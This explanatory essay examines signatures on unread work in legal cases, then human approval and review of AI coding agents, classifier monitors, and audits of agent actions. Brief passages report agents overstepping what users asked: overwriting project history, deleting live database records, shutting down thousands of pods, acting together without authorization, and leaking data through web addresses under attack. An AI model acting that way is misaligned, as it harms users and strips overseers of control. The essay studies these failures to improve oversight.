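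A failed audit makes the position of certifying officers look worse, though it doesn't mean that the money is gone. These officers may rely on data from approved systems, but many of the department's roughly 149 financial management systems are inadequate or outdated. To get through the 2026 audit without depending on the oldest ones, officials took data from 61 core systems on a newer platform and drew statistical samples for the auditors. Certifying officers sign every day and can't do this for each payment.

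Even without a pass, the annual audits have saved money, improved systems and given the department a clearer view of what it owns, according to GAO. They also give some evidence about personal liability. The Marine Corps has had a clean opinion every year since fiscal 2023, while the Army is still working towards one, with a target of 2028. Certifying officers in both work under the same federal liability law, so the law can't explain the difference. The Army itself points to its records. It was running more than 1,300 separate business systems in 2019 and has since cut them to about 200.

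## Signatures on work the signer did not read

A certifying officer who signs for a file of 5,000 payments has not read most of the vouchers, but the law sets out which payments the officer may have to repay. The law is this clear about few other signatures. Courts have had to decide what it means when a minister, a tax supervisor or an insurance company's doctor signs something that other people or a computer prepared, and they have given different answers.

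### The Secretary of Agriculture and the stockyards

In June 1933 the US Secretary of Agriculture signed an order capping what agents at the Kansas City stockyards could charge for selling livestock. The law required a "full hearing" first. An examiner had taken the evidence, and an Acting Secretary had listened to the lawyers' arguments. The agents claimed that the Secretary had neither heard nor read any of it and had relied on private conversations with the department's employees.

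In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the U.S. Supreme Court held that livestock market agents had been denied a proper hearing if, as they alleged, the Secretary of Agriculture had set their rates without considering the evidence or arguments himself. "The one who decides must hear," wrote Chief Justice Hughes. Staff could still take, sift and analyse evidence, but whoever made the findings had to weigh it. Another official had heard the oral arguments but took no responsibility for the order. If the Secretary had assigned the whole decision to that official, the only question would have been whether he could delegate it.

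Hughes reasoned that courts treat an agency's findings of fact as largely settled because they assume that the official who made the findings studied the evidence. If the official did not, judges have no reason to defer.

The dispute came back to the Court three more times. In *Morgan v. United States* (1938), the Court struck down the order for lack of a full hearing. The Secretary issued a new order in 1939, and this time the agents' lawyers got the Secretary onto the witness stand and asked how much of the record the Secretary had studied. The record ran to 1,340 printed pages, plus thousands of pages of exhibits. Reading the printed pages alone would take about 45 hours at two minutes a page.

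In *United States v. Morgan* (1941) the Court ruled that the lawyers should never have been allowed to question the Secretary of Agriculture about how he reached his decision. Justice Frankfurter compared him to a judge, who cannot be questioned that way either. Since 1971 the Court has generally allowed such questions only after a strong showing of bad faith, or when an agency left no findings that explain its decision.

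An official has to consider the evidence, but someone who suspects that the official failed to do so usually can't find out. A decent argument for this is that a Secretary whom every losing party could cross-examine would have little time left to read the evidence. But it also means a court can't tell a careful order written entirely by staff from one the Secretary studied for a week.

### Ministers who never see the file

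During the Second World War, an official at the Ministry of Works requisitioned a factory. Its owner, Carltona Ltd, objected that the law gave this power to the Commissioners of Works and that no commissioner had personally considered the matter. The English Court of Appeal rejected the argument in 1943. Lord Greene reasoned that ministers have far too many functions to attend to each one, and that Parliament could not have meant a minister to consider every one of thousands of requisitions. The UK Supreme Court quotes his judgment in *R v Adams (Northern Ireland)* (2020).

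Under this "Carltona principle", the official's act is legally the minister's own. In *Forsey, R (on the application of) v The Northern Derbyshire Magistrates' Court*, the official is the minister's "alter ego" rather than a delegate, and must be suitably qualified. The minister remains responsible to Parliament for what the department does. This is accountability in Bovens's sense, and it doesn't require the minister to have read anything. The American judges in 1936 cared more about whether the order rested on the evidence than about who would explain it afterwards. They also thought setting rates was more like a trial than ordinary administration.

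The two doctrines are more similar than they appear, because neither was designed for a case that no one has considered at all. In Carltona's case, a competent official had considered the requisition and decided on it. In the stockyards case, if the agents were right, no one person had both considered the matter and decided it.

The Carltona principle also has limits. In 1973 the British government detained Gerry Adams, later the leader of Sinn Féin, without trial in Northern Ireland. A junior minister signed the order, but the law allowed detention only where it appeared "to the Secretary of State" that someone was involved in terrorism. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court held that the Secretary of State should have considered the case personally, and quashed Adams's convictions for trying to escape.

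The wording of the law mattered most, but the judges also considered how much was at stake and how much work it would have been for the minister to decide each case personally. A later Secretary of State, Merlyn Rees, had considered every such order himself. By contrast, courts had let junior ministers decide how long life prisoners must serve, partly because there were 274 such cases in 1990. Administrative Law Matters' *Escape from Carltona* concludes that the principle has much less force where a minister could manage the work personally.

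The government disagrees with the ruling, arguing in a statement on *The Northern Ireland Troubles Bill* (2025) that the Secretary of State would undoubtedly have reached the same decision on the same material. It proposed to treat junior ministers' orders as having always been valid, and was still arguing for the bill in May 2026 (debate reproduced by Parallel Parliament, 2026). The government may be right about Adams. But if an order is valid whenever the right person would have agreed to it, a law requiring that person's own judgment has an effect only when someone can prove that person would have refused.

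### A letter nobody had decided to send

In November 2014 an Australian taxpayer, Joseph Pintarich, owed A$1,156,788, of which about A$335,000 was interest. His accountant asked the tax office to cancel the interest. An officer named Ian Celantano handled the request and spoke to both of them by telephone. On 8 December the office sent Pintarich a letter in the name of a Deputy Commissioner, agreeing to accept a lump sum of A$839,115.43, "inclusive of" estimated interest, by 30 January. Pintarich showed the letter to a bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The office then refused to cancel the rest of the interest.

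Celantano typed some details into one of hundreds of template letters, and a computer produced the letter and sent it from another location. Celantano never read it. Celantano also had not decided anything about the interest, wrongly believing that cancelling more than A$75,000 needed a senior officer's approval.

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), all three judges of the Federal Court of Australia agreed that the natural reading of the letter was that the lump sum would settle everything owed. But two of them held that the tax office had made no decision about the interest. They reasoned that a decision of this kind needs both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it. They found only the outward act, so the office could later refuse to waive the interest.

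Justice Kerr dissented, reasoning that Celantano had the authority to cancel the interest, was doing an assigned job and meant to send Pintarich a letter. Kerr compared this to an officer who dictates a letter and signs a faulty version without checking it, which would still count as a decision. A court's order is also binding when it fails to express what the judge intended. The public could not rely on official letters if an office could disown them because of an officer's thoughts, which readers cannot see. Kerr added that government computers already make many decisions with no human mental process, so a definition of "decision" that requires one is becoming outdated. Kerr also doubted the majority's view that such cases were unlikely to arise often.

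The dissent is more convincing on who should bear the consequences of the error. Celantano could have prevented it by asking to see the letter, while Pintarich and the bank had no reason to suspect a mistake. US courts hold company directors responsible for a prospectus they never read, and it is hard to see why a tax office should be treated more leniently. The majority's approach prevents the loss of public money through an accidental keystroke, but the office could have argued instead that it had made an invalid decision and was entitled to remake it, and it chose not to.

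Australia's highest court refused to hear an appeal in the case in October 2018 (The Tax Institute, 2018). A senator also questioned the tax commissioners about it (Lian, *A bad look*). Legislatures can avoid the problem by stating that a computer's output counts as the agency's decision, as Australia did in 2011 for registering business names.

### A supervisor's signature on a tax penalty

Since 1998, US law has barred the IRS from imposing most penalties unless each is "personally approved (in writing)" by the immediate supervisor of the employee who proposed it. Congress wanted to protect taxpayers from abuse. White & Case's *Courts and Congress say IRS must approve civil tax penalties in writing* describes how the IRS often uses penalties as bargaining chips to get people to accept a larger tax bill.

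Litigation over the rule increased sharply in 2017, after a federal appeals court enforced it in *Chai v. Commissioner*. Taxpayers have mostly argued about when the supervisor must sign, but in *Computer Sciences Corporation v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2025) the company argued about what signing involves. It had claimed a capital loss of $651.2 million, and the IRS sought $276.5 million in tax and a $45.6 million penalty. The supervisor, Richard Guastello, had approved the penalty on four documents in two months, signing the first on the day it arrived.

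The company objected that Guastello had not considered whether it had a "reasonable basis" for claiming the loss, which can be a defence. One of the four documents was a worksheet with a question about whether the taxpayer had attached either of two disclosure forms. The company had attached a different form, so the agent answered no, and the instructions were then to skip the question about reasonable basis.

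The U.S. Tax Court held that Guastello's signatures were enough to meet the written-approval requirement for the penalty. *IRS met written-supervisory-approval requirement for penalty*, in The Tax Adviser, explains that no court has required a particular depth of review, and that judges do not ask how much time or effort the supervisor spent. Appeals courts require only that the supervisor approve the penalty while still able to refuse it, and not "so late as to be a vain act". The judge added that Guastello had met the company's representatives and taken notes on their argument. The signatures would have satisfied the rule even if Guastello had signed blindly.

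The Taxpayer Advocate Service, an independent office within the IRS, warns that a supervisor's approval of a penalty can become a rubber stamp when it comes late. Leddy's *House Passes Two Taxpayer Protection Bills* reports that the House of Representatives passed a bill on 1 December 2025 that would require approval before the IRS first mentions a penalty to the taxpayer in writing. Supervisors could then refuse more easily, because no one would have to withdraw a threat already made, but the bill would not make them read the file.

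The rule also has an exception for penalties "automatically calculated through electronic means". In a 2019 case, the Walquists did not reply to the IRS about unreported income, and its computer system added a penalty and issued the formal notice. The court ruled that no supervisor had to approve the penalty because no person had reviewed it, according to Tax Notes' *Tax Court Upholds Deficiencies, Imposes Frivolous Argument Penalty*. Camp's *Lesson From The Tax Court* uses a trucking company's case from 2023 to show that the boundary of the exception is also disputed.

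The exception makes some sense because a computer doesn't add penalties to gain an advantage in a negotiation. But a software fault can produce thousands of wrong penalties that nobody has looked at. The Taxpayer Advocate Service has asked Congress to remove negligence penalties from the exception. That is sensible, because negligence depends on how much care a taxpayer took, which a computer can't work out from a missing number.

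Pintarich lost because no person had made the decision. No person had made the decision in the Walquists' case either, but they still lost. The laws and facts were different, but each time the tax office benefited because no one had thought about the case.

### Ten thousand affidavits a month

In many US states a lender has to go to court to take a borrower's house. The lender normally files an affidavit, a sworn statement in which an employee confirms from personal knowledge what the borrower owes. If the borrower doesn't contest it, the judge may rely on it alone.

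Jeffrey Stephan, who led a team at the lender GMAC Mortgage, testified in 2009 and 2010 that he signed roughly 10,000 foreclosure documents a month. That is about one a minute over 21 eight-hour working days. Stephan compared some figures with the company's records but didn't read the rest of each affidavit or check that the supporting documents were attached. A notary later falsely certified that Stephan had sworn to the contents in person.

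Even when every figure was right, these affidavits contained false statements about how the signers knew the figures. GMAC stopped evictions in 23 states in September 2010, and signing affidavits unread became known as "robo-signing". At DocX, a Georgia company that prepared mortgage papers for lenders, employees signed one another's names. Its founder, Lorraine Brown, pleaded guilty over more than a million such documents and was sentenced in 2013 to five years in prison.

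Federal regulators examined about 2,800 foreclosure files and reported in 2011 that the borrowers had generally been far behind on their payments. They also found a small number of sales that should not have gone ahead, for instance because the borrower was in bankruptcy. Most of the affidavits probably led to the right result, as the banks maintained. But a court asks for affidavits to find the few exceptions, and someone signing one a minute would almost certainly miss them.

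In February 2012 the five largest mortgage servicers, including GMAC, agreed to a $25 billion settlement with the federal government and 49 states. Most of it was relief for borrowers, such as reduced loan balances. About $1.5 billion went to people who had lost their homes, roughly $1,500 per recipient. The servicers also promised that anyone who signed an affidavit would have personal knowledge of the facts in it.

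### 1.2 seconds per claim

In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna's PXDX system checked whether the test or treatment in a claim was on the list Cigna accepted for the patient's diagnosis. If it wasn't, the system put the claim in a batch for a doctor to reject. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds.

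Cigna replied that the system used simple sorting technology to speed up payment for common, inexpensive procedures, and that it did not deny anyone care because the review came after treatment. But a patient whose claim is denied after a test still has to pay for the test. Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* adds that patients received a vaguely worded letter and had to go through further review before they could dispute the decision. According to ProPublica, Cigna expected only about 5% of people to appeal.

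Customers sued in California in July 2023. In March 2025 a federal judge dismissed part of the case and allowed part of it to continue.

When a claim is denied only because a test isn't on the list, the doctor's name on the denial suggests a medical judgment that nobody made. Cigna's best defence is that such denials need no medical judgment. At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials took about 100 hours. Doctors could have spent that time reading 600 randomly chosen claims for ten minutes each. If they had found no mistakes, the Rule of Three would put the error rate below about 0.5%, and a doctor could then honestly have signed a statement that the list worked.

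### When a signature still assigns responsibility

A signature on work that others prepared makes the signer responsible in a useful way only if the signer could have refused to sign, had enough time and information to find a reason to refuse, and would face some consequence for being wrong.

Signers must be able to refuse in practice. Guastello could have sent the penalty back, but a doctor who opens every file in a batch of 50 may fall behind colleagues who don't. If refusing slows signers down and approving never does, most will approve.

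Simple multiplication shows whether a signer had time to read the documents, and 10,000 a month was clearly too many. But a signer with enough time may still lack the necessary information. Celantano probably had a minute to spare for one letter worth hundreds of thousands of dollars, but the system sent it without showing it to anyone. Guastello's worksheet also drew attention away from the one question the company wanted answered.

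Celantano's mistake cost Pintarich money but apparently cost Celantano nothing. The penalty need not be large. Elmore, the certifying officer, owed only $402.81. A judge can also fine a lawyer whose AI-written filing cites cases that don't exist.

An organisation can also check whether its signers ever refuse. Suppose 1% of forms should be refused and a supervisor signs 500 in a row. The chance that all 500 were good is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%, so it is much more likely that the supervisor isn't reading the forms or can't recognise a bad one. To use this test, the organisation needs an estimate of how many forms are bad, which it can get from a random audit.

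Where a signer fails the test, the signature shouldn't settle who is responsible. Thompson would look to whoever arranged the work, as prosecutors did in the DocX case. The same reasoning is the best defence of the Carltona principle. A minister can't claim to have read each requisition, but can choose qualified officials, find out how they decide, and lose office if they decide badly. Patent offices similarly let examiners sign alone only after checking their work. In each case the senior person should sign for the procedure, and whoever signs an individual case should have read it.

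## AI agents: what people approve and what they read

A supervisor who signs 500 forms in a row without refusing one probably isn't reading them. People who work with AI agents are often in a similar position, because many agents ask permission before they act. The best data on how people respond come from programming, where agents are much more common than in other work, according to a study by the AI company Anthropic reported in The Decoder.

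### How much one person has to check

*SWE-chat* (2026) is a Stanford University collection of almost 18,000 sessions in which programmers used agents on public software projects. It contains more than 229,000 requests from people and 2 million actions by agents, or about nine actions per request and 111 per session. In 41% of sessions, agents wrote virtually all the code that went into the project. At ten seconds per action, checking an average session would take a little under 20 minutes, and someone running five agents at once would need about an hour and a half.

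Programmers usually submit finished work as a "pull request", a set of proposed changes that others can read before someone merges it into the program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 programmers at a company that set out in mid-2025 to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. By April 2026, that number had risen to 2.09 times its earlier level. If the engineers review one another's work, each now has about twice as much to review.

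Individual contributions can also be large. In the public code of OpenAI's Codex agent, the research group Epoch AI found a small but growing share of days on which a single contributor produced work that AI models estimated would have taken an experienced programmer more than 24 hours without AI. Epoch AI treats these estimates as an upper bound on the time saved.

People can check an agent's work at several points. Suppose an online shop asks an agent to repair its checkout page. The agent may show an approval prompt before it deletes a file, and wait for a yes or no. When the agent has finished, a programmer can review the whole change before it goes live. Software can do part of the approval or the review, for example by blocking the deletion or testing whether the page still works. Once the change is live, someone can monitor the shop's orders to see whether customers stop paying.

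Reviewing finished code comes too late to stop an agent from deleting a file, and may not reveal the deletion. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 programmers about how they review agents' code and approve agents' actions. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Programmers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't, so warning people about the risks may not help much.

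The survey relies on volunteers' descriptions of their own habits. Wu and colleagues also had to screen out answers that people might not have written themselves, including one that began, "A strong survey response would be:".

### Prompts that nearly everyone approves

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approved 97% of approval prompts but rejected 39% of the plans the agent showed them for the work ahead.

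The 97% approval rate doesn't prove that people were careless, because most of the commands were probably harmless and a careful reader would have approved those too. Users do reject plans, but that is an easier decision, because a plan is in plain language and people may turn it down just because they prefer another approach. A prompt usually concerns one technical command in the middle of a task, and refusing it holds up the work. At the average rate, someone who sees 200 prompts in a day will approve 194 of them. After enough prompts, an approval can be as weak a sign of review as a doctor's name on one of Cigna's batch denials.

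Many users avoid the prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% had at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands (typed instructions to the computer). A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed. Wu and colleagues cite earlier usage data showing that experienced users more often let the agent act without asking than beginners do, but also interrupt it more often. So some of them may have switched from approving each step to watching the work.

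### One dangerous command in each session

Anthropic also ran an experiment to compare people with an automatic check. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated but not what behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the firm recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran if they did.

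The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's classifier, an AI model that decides whether to allow or block an action, stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The published totals give this breakdown:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Together, the two checks would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. Those six were about 5% of the 116 commands the classifier missed, so the testers would have been a poor backup for it.

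The share of dangerous commands that people stopped also fell, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue can explain that decline, but not why people let through about five in six dangerous commands early on.

The gap between 13.6% and 89% is much too large to be chance. But the testers worked in an environment built for the study and had nothing of their own at stake, and a programmer about to lose a real customer database might read more carefully. Each tester also saw only one planted command, so the early and late figures compare different people, and Anthropic doesn't explain how the moment for each command was chosen. If testers who clicked quickly were more likely to reach a fiftieth prompt, they could account for some of the decline.

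Anthropic sells the product and benefits if customers trust the classifier, since an agent that asks fewer questions can work alone for longer. The result also depends on what counted as "clearly dangerous". A classifier instructed to block mass deletions, for example, will do well in a test full of them.

The experiment also doesn't measure false alarms, so a check that blocked every command would have scored 100%. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports that in a test on 10,000 real actions from the company's staff, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless ones. It also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had tried to do more than the user wanted. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For instance, one user had asked an agent to "clean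 up" a pull request, which did not clearly allow it to overwrite the project's history.

Claude Code lets an agent read files and edit those inside the project without a classifier check, because reading changes nothing and programmers can review the edits later. Most other actions go through a fast filter, and the ones it flags get a slower second check. The classifier receives the user's requests and the agent's attempted actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to allow something it shouldn't.

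Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting records from a live database, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose which method to use, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier jobs. Another limitation is that an AI model graded the harm.

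On 14 August the classifier replaced approval prompts as the default for new sessions on several of Anthropic's paid plans. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The advice is reasonable, but the experiment gives little reason to think an ordinary approval prompt will make people review those changes well.

### Code that nobody seems to have reviewed

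*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that agents had submitted to popular public projects. Of these, 61.4% had no recorded review, 22.6% had reviews only from AI agents, and 15.9% showed some human participation.

A maintainer can read a change and merge it without commenting, so these figures don't prove that 84% of the code went unread. The problem also isn't new. In projects with pull requests from both agents and people, humans visibly took part in reviewing about 30% of the agents' and about 31% of the people's. But about 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI agent, such as to fix an error, compared with under 2% on people's. The remaining comments include short ones such as "thanks", so even visible participation doesn't always mean that someone read the code.

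*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that about 80% of pull requests written with AI by people who did not own the code were merged without explicit review. This is worrying because these contributors may know the project least. But *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code. These findings can both be true if reviewers ignore many changes and work harder on the ones they open.

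Amplifying (2026) found a human reviewer for 44% of 268 merged pull requests from agents in late 2026, and the share varied sharply between agents. The sample is small, and results in this field depend heavily on what researchers include. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) points out that studies using the same dataset have reached opposite conclusions about whether agents' changes take more or less effort to review.

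Public projects may also differ from companies, and most of the evidence on companies comes from firms that sell tools for this problem. ITPro's *So much for ‘trust but verify’* reports on a survey by Sonar, a code review company, in which 96% of programmers did not fully trust AI-written code to work correctly, but fewer than half said they reviewed it before adding it to a project. Faros AI's *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026) draws on two years of data from 22,000 programmers. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* reports Faros's finding that merges with no review rose by 31.3%, but this figure does not show how common they were before.

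According to Osmani, code went unreviewed because reviewers couldn't keep up, and nobody decided to stop reviewing. By contrast, a US payment office needs a written sampling plan before it can leave small vouchers unexamined. If Osmani is right, these companies began leaving code unread without choosing which code to skip.

### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

In early March 2026, Amazon's shopping site had several outages. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* cites reports of about 120,000 lost orders on 2 March and 6.3 million on 5 March.

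The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* summarises a Financial Times report based on internal Amazon documents. One briefing described a "trend of incidents" linked to AI-assisted changes. Junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer to sign off such changes.

Amazon calls the claim about new approval requirements false. It says that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and that only one involved AI tools. In that one, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) covers both the reported rule and Amazon's denial. According to Fortune (2026), the Financial Times saw two versions of a document for the meeting about the outages, and someone had removed a reference to AI-assisted changes from the later one.

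The public evidence doesn't show whether Amazon ever planned or introduced the rule. The Safety Mag also describes a 90-day period of stricter reviews and extra approvals for changes to critical systems. If these applied whether or not an engineer had used AI, that report and Amazon's denial could both be accurate.

A sign-off rule would have given senior engineers more to read and blurred responsibility, as the patent office's rule did. It also might not have prevented the incident Amazon describes, unless the senior engineer happened to know that the wiki was out of date.

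Amazon attributes that incident to an engineering team's error and says its systems let the error spread further than they should have. It also blamed "user error" for an earlier interruption at its cloud business that the Financial Times had linked to AI. On Dennis Thompson's account of responsibility, an engineer's mistake wouldn't excuse whoever designed a system that let one mistake do so much damage.

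### Who watches after release

Companies that can't read everything beforehand depend more on monitoring afterwards. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards for the US government and industry, studied how they do this. Its paper *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on three workshops held in spring 2025 with experts from government, companies and universities, and on a review of 87 papers.

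Participants wanted trusted standards for monitoring but couldn't find any. They had trouble scaling up human monitoring when a company introduced AI quickly, and some didn't know what to do if a monitor found something odd. Records were often scattered across computer systems, which makes it hard to reconstruct what an agent did. FINRA has similarly warned brokerage firms that agents' work can be hard to trace.

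Rao and colleagues list "Who is responsible for monitoring?" among the open questions, along with who should put things right after an incident. They collected opinions in workshops and did not measure how common each problem is. The workshops took place more than a year before the latest agents appeared, so some companies may have better tools now, though better tools would not settle who is responsible when everyone ignores an alarm.

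### How agents differ from clerks

Agents that run on the same model with the same instructions tend to make the same errors, although a model can give different answers to the same request. Two clerks may misunderstand a rule in different ways, and a colleague may get it right. With agents, one misunderstanding can affect ten thousand cases, and a second copy of the model checking the work may miss the error. But a correction can reach every copy at once, whereas an office has to retrain its clerks one by one.

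Agents also act fast. In a long session at Anthropic, an agent tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 pods, which are small units of running software, and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of chips. The classifier flagged the commands before they ran. A clerk who wrongly closed one file a minute would need more than 33 hours to close 2,000, and someone would probably notice before then.

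An agent can leave a full log of its instructions, commands and results, while a clerk usually leaves a finished form and perhaps a note. The log is useful only if the deployer keeps it and can put its parts together, which many of NIST's participants found hard. It also covers only the agent's side of the work. In most of the pull requests that Duma and colleagues examined, anyone can inspect the proposed code, but there is no record of whether a person read it.

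Finally, an agent has no savings from which to repay a bad payment, so any compensation has to come from a person or a company. It also can't lose a job or a salary. A deployer can switch it off, but a replacement running on the same model with the same instructions will probably make the same mistake.

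## Using triage and random audit on AI agents

Suppose a company's AI agents answer customers, issue refunds and update records, taking 200,000 actions a day in total. Four employees who spend about five minutes on each action can read 400 a day, or one in 500. The company can choose those 400 by triage, at random, or by a mix of the two. Tax offices and securities regulators face the same choice, but their methods depend on conditions that AI agents only partly meet.

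### Sorting by reversibility and harm

Triage is tolerable at the IRS and the SEC partly because the errors it misses can still be corrected later. The IRS generally has three years to demand more tax on a return it ignored, and a company can correct a filing that the SEC never opened. An AI agent's errors often can't be corrected afterward. If an agent sends a customer's medical records to a stranger, an employee who reads the log the next morning can't get them back.

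A deployer should therefore sort an agent's actions for review by how likely a mistake is, how bad it would be, and whether anyone could reverse it. Suppose an agent mislabels one support ticket in ten, and each error costs $5. It also sends one payment in 1,000 to the wrong account, and each error costs $20,000. The expected loss is $0.50 per ticket and $20 per payment, but if the deployer sorted only by the likelihood of error, staff would review the tickets first.

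*AURA-Eval* (2026), a framework for testing agents, scores severity, scale and reversibility separately. A leaked password is equally severe whether it reaches one person or a thousand, but the scale differs. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) judges risk by an agent's actions alone, so it rates an unsupervised agent that can only read as less risky than one that drafts a wire transfer for a person to approve with one click. That seems right, because people readily approve such requests.

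It is easy to misjudge whether an action can be reversed. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) counts an action as fully reversible only if a complete record of the earlier state exists, the agent or its user can restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. In one of the paper's tests, someone added a row to a database table that an agent had created. Deleting the table made the database look the same as before the agent acted, but it also destroyed the other person's row.

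Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools that agents can use into five classes. About 62% fell into the safest class, which covers read-only actions, and just over 21% into the riskiest, which includes sending messages to outsiders. These classifications are draft judgements about the tools and don't measure what agents do with them, but they suggest that much of an agent's work needs little human review.

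Sorting actions one at a time can still miss a dangerous combination. Reading a customer's file and opening a web page are each harmless, but an agent that does both may leak the file through the web address. Waghmare and Sufi replayed old records of agents under attack. A rule that factored in what the agent had already read flagged the harmful step in all 29 attacks they could trace, while a rule that only separated reading from writing flagged it in 18. The first rule added only nine approval prompts across 1,209 harmless runs, but its whole advantage came from treating web pages as a possible leak. Agents have also acted together in ways nobody authorized, which a rule applied to one agent at a time may miss too.

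### Who writes the rule

Payment offices and brokerage firms try to keep the people who check work independent of those who benefit from it. With agents, the people slowed down by a rule often write its exceptions. Anthropic writes the main instructions for the classifier in its coding agent and more than 20 default rules on what to block, and customers can add their own trusted systems, blocks and exceptions. As of June 2026, about 48% of active users of the command-line version had written permission rules that let the agent run any or nearly any shell command. Anthropic now ignores such broad rules while the classifier is running.

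People also disagree about which class an action belongs in. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the draft ratings, Sufi's rating matched the draft in 75 cases, was higher in 67 and was lower in six. These counts are a poor measure of how often experts disagree, because the sample included extra tools from the difficult middle classes and Sufi approved most of the ratings in batches after an AI had suggested them. But some of the disagreements were about real choices, such as whether a change that happens to send someone a notification counts as disclosure. Somebody has to settle such questions before the agents start work.

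*The Controllability Trap* (2026), on military agents, divides the job among four parties. Developers classify the actions, the agencies that buy the system verify the classification, commanders set how much irreversible harm an agent may cause before it must stop and ask, and national regulators set minimum standards. A company could similarly have its engineers draft the rule and a unit that gains nothing from speed approve it. Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, argues that the important judgements are made before deployment, when objectives and thresholds are chosen, so someone who reviews only the results is too late to change them. Dennis Thompson's proposal to make named people responsible for how an organisation arranges its work would cover whoever chose the thresholds.

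Agents could meet one condition, recording the reasons, better than any of the older offices. The SEC's reviewers would need about a minute to write down why they chose a company, while software can attach the rule, its version and the result to every action with almost no extra work. Companies still have to turn this logging on and keep the records. The public records used in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) did not show whether a person had also reviewed the changes.

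### When the sorter has the same blind spots

No one can sort 200,000 actions a day by hand, so an AI model will usually do it. If two checks each miss 10% of bad actions and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 1%. If they miss the same ones, the second check adds nothing. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that a coding agent and a reviewer from the same model family are close to the second case, because they learned from the same data.

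Using another company's model to check an agent's work helps, but only to a limited extent, because models from different companies often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from three companies, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

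In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and scripts. Two separate reviews by the model that had written the originals found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by another company's model found 56.7%. Some of the gain may come from the other company's model being a better reviewer, because two reviews by it did about as well as the mixed pair.

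The IRS relies on random audits to catch cheating that its risk score misses, such as landlords' invented repair bills. A deployer can audit AI agents at random for the same reason.

### Reading 400 of 200,000 actions

A random audit needs a complete list to draw from, readers who can recognise a bad case, and a rule that nobody may drop a case because it looks fine. Agents' biggest advantage is in supplying the list, because an agent's log is ready as soon as the agent has acted, whereas a taxpayer may need weeks to find receipts. But the audit can't draw actions that were never logged, and Rao and colleagues count logs scattered across computer systems among the barriers to monitoring.

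Suppose one action in 1,000 is bad, or 200 a day. Of the 200,000 actions, 4,000 are irreversible, and one in 200 of those is bad. With the usual formula, 1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*, the staff's chances are:

| What staff read each day | Bad actions in the group | Chance of finding at least one | Average number found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 from all 200,000 | 200 | 33% | 0.4 |
| 300 from the 4,000 irreversible | 20 | 78% | 1.5 |
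| 100 from the other 196,000 | 180 | 9% | 0.1 |

Reading 300 irreversible actions and 100 others is clearly better than reading 400 from all the actions. Reading the 100 others (last row) takes a quarter of the staff's time, but over 30 days it gives them about a 94% chance of finding at least one bad action. It is also the only way to learn whether the rule has put dangerous actions in the wrong group.

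The 78% is only partly reassuring, because on an average day staff do not read 18.5 of the 20 bad irreversible actions. The 1.5 they do find also cause damage unless the company holds actions until someone has read them. Holding and reading all 4,000 would take about 40 people instead of four, so the company has to let its agents take fewer irreversible actions or accept the losses.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that detection is not enough when a harm is both irreversible and larger than the firm can accept. In that case, the firm should either deny the agent permission or require authorisation through a separate route with no AI agent. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) likewise concludes that reviewing payments or e-mails to outsiders afterwards can be insufficient if the remaining risk is unacceptable.

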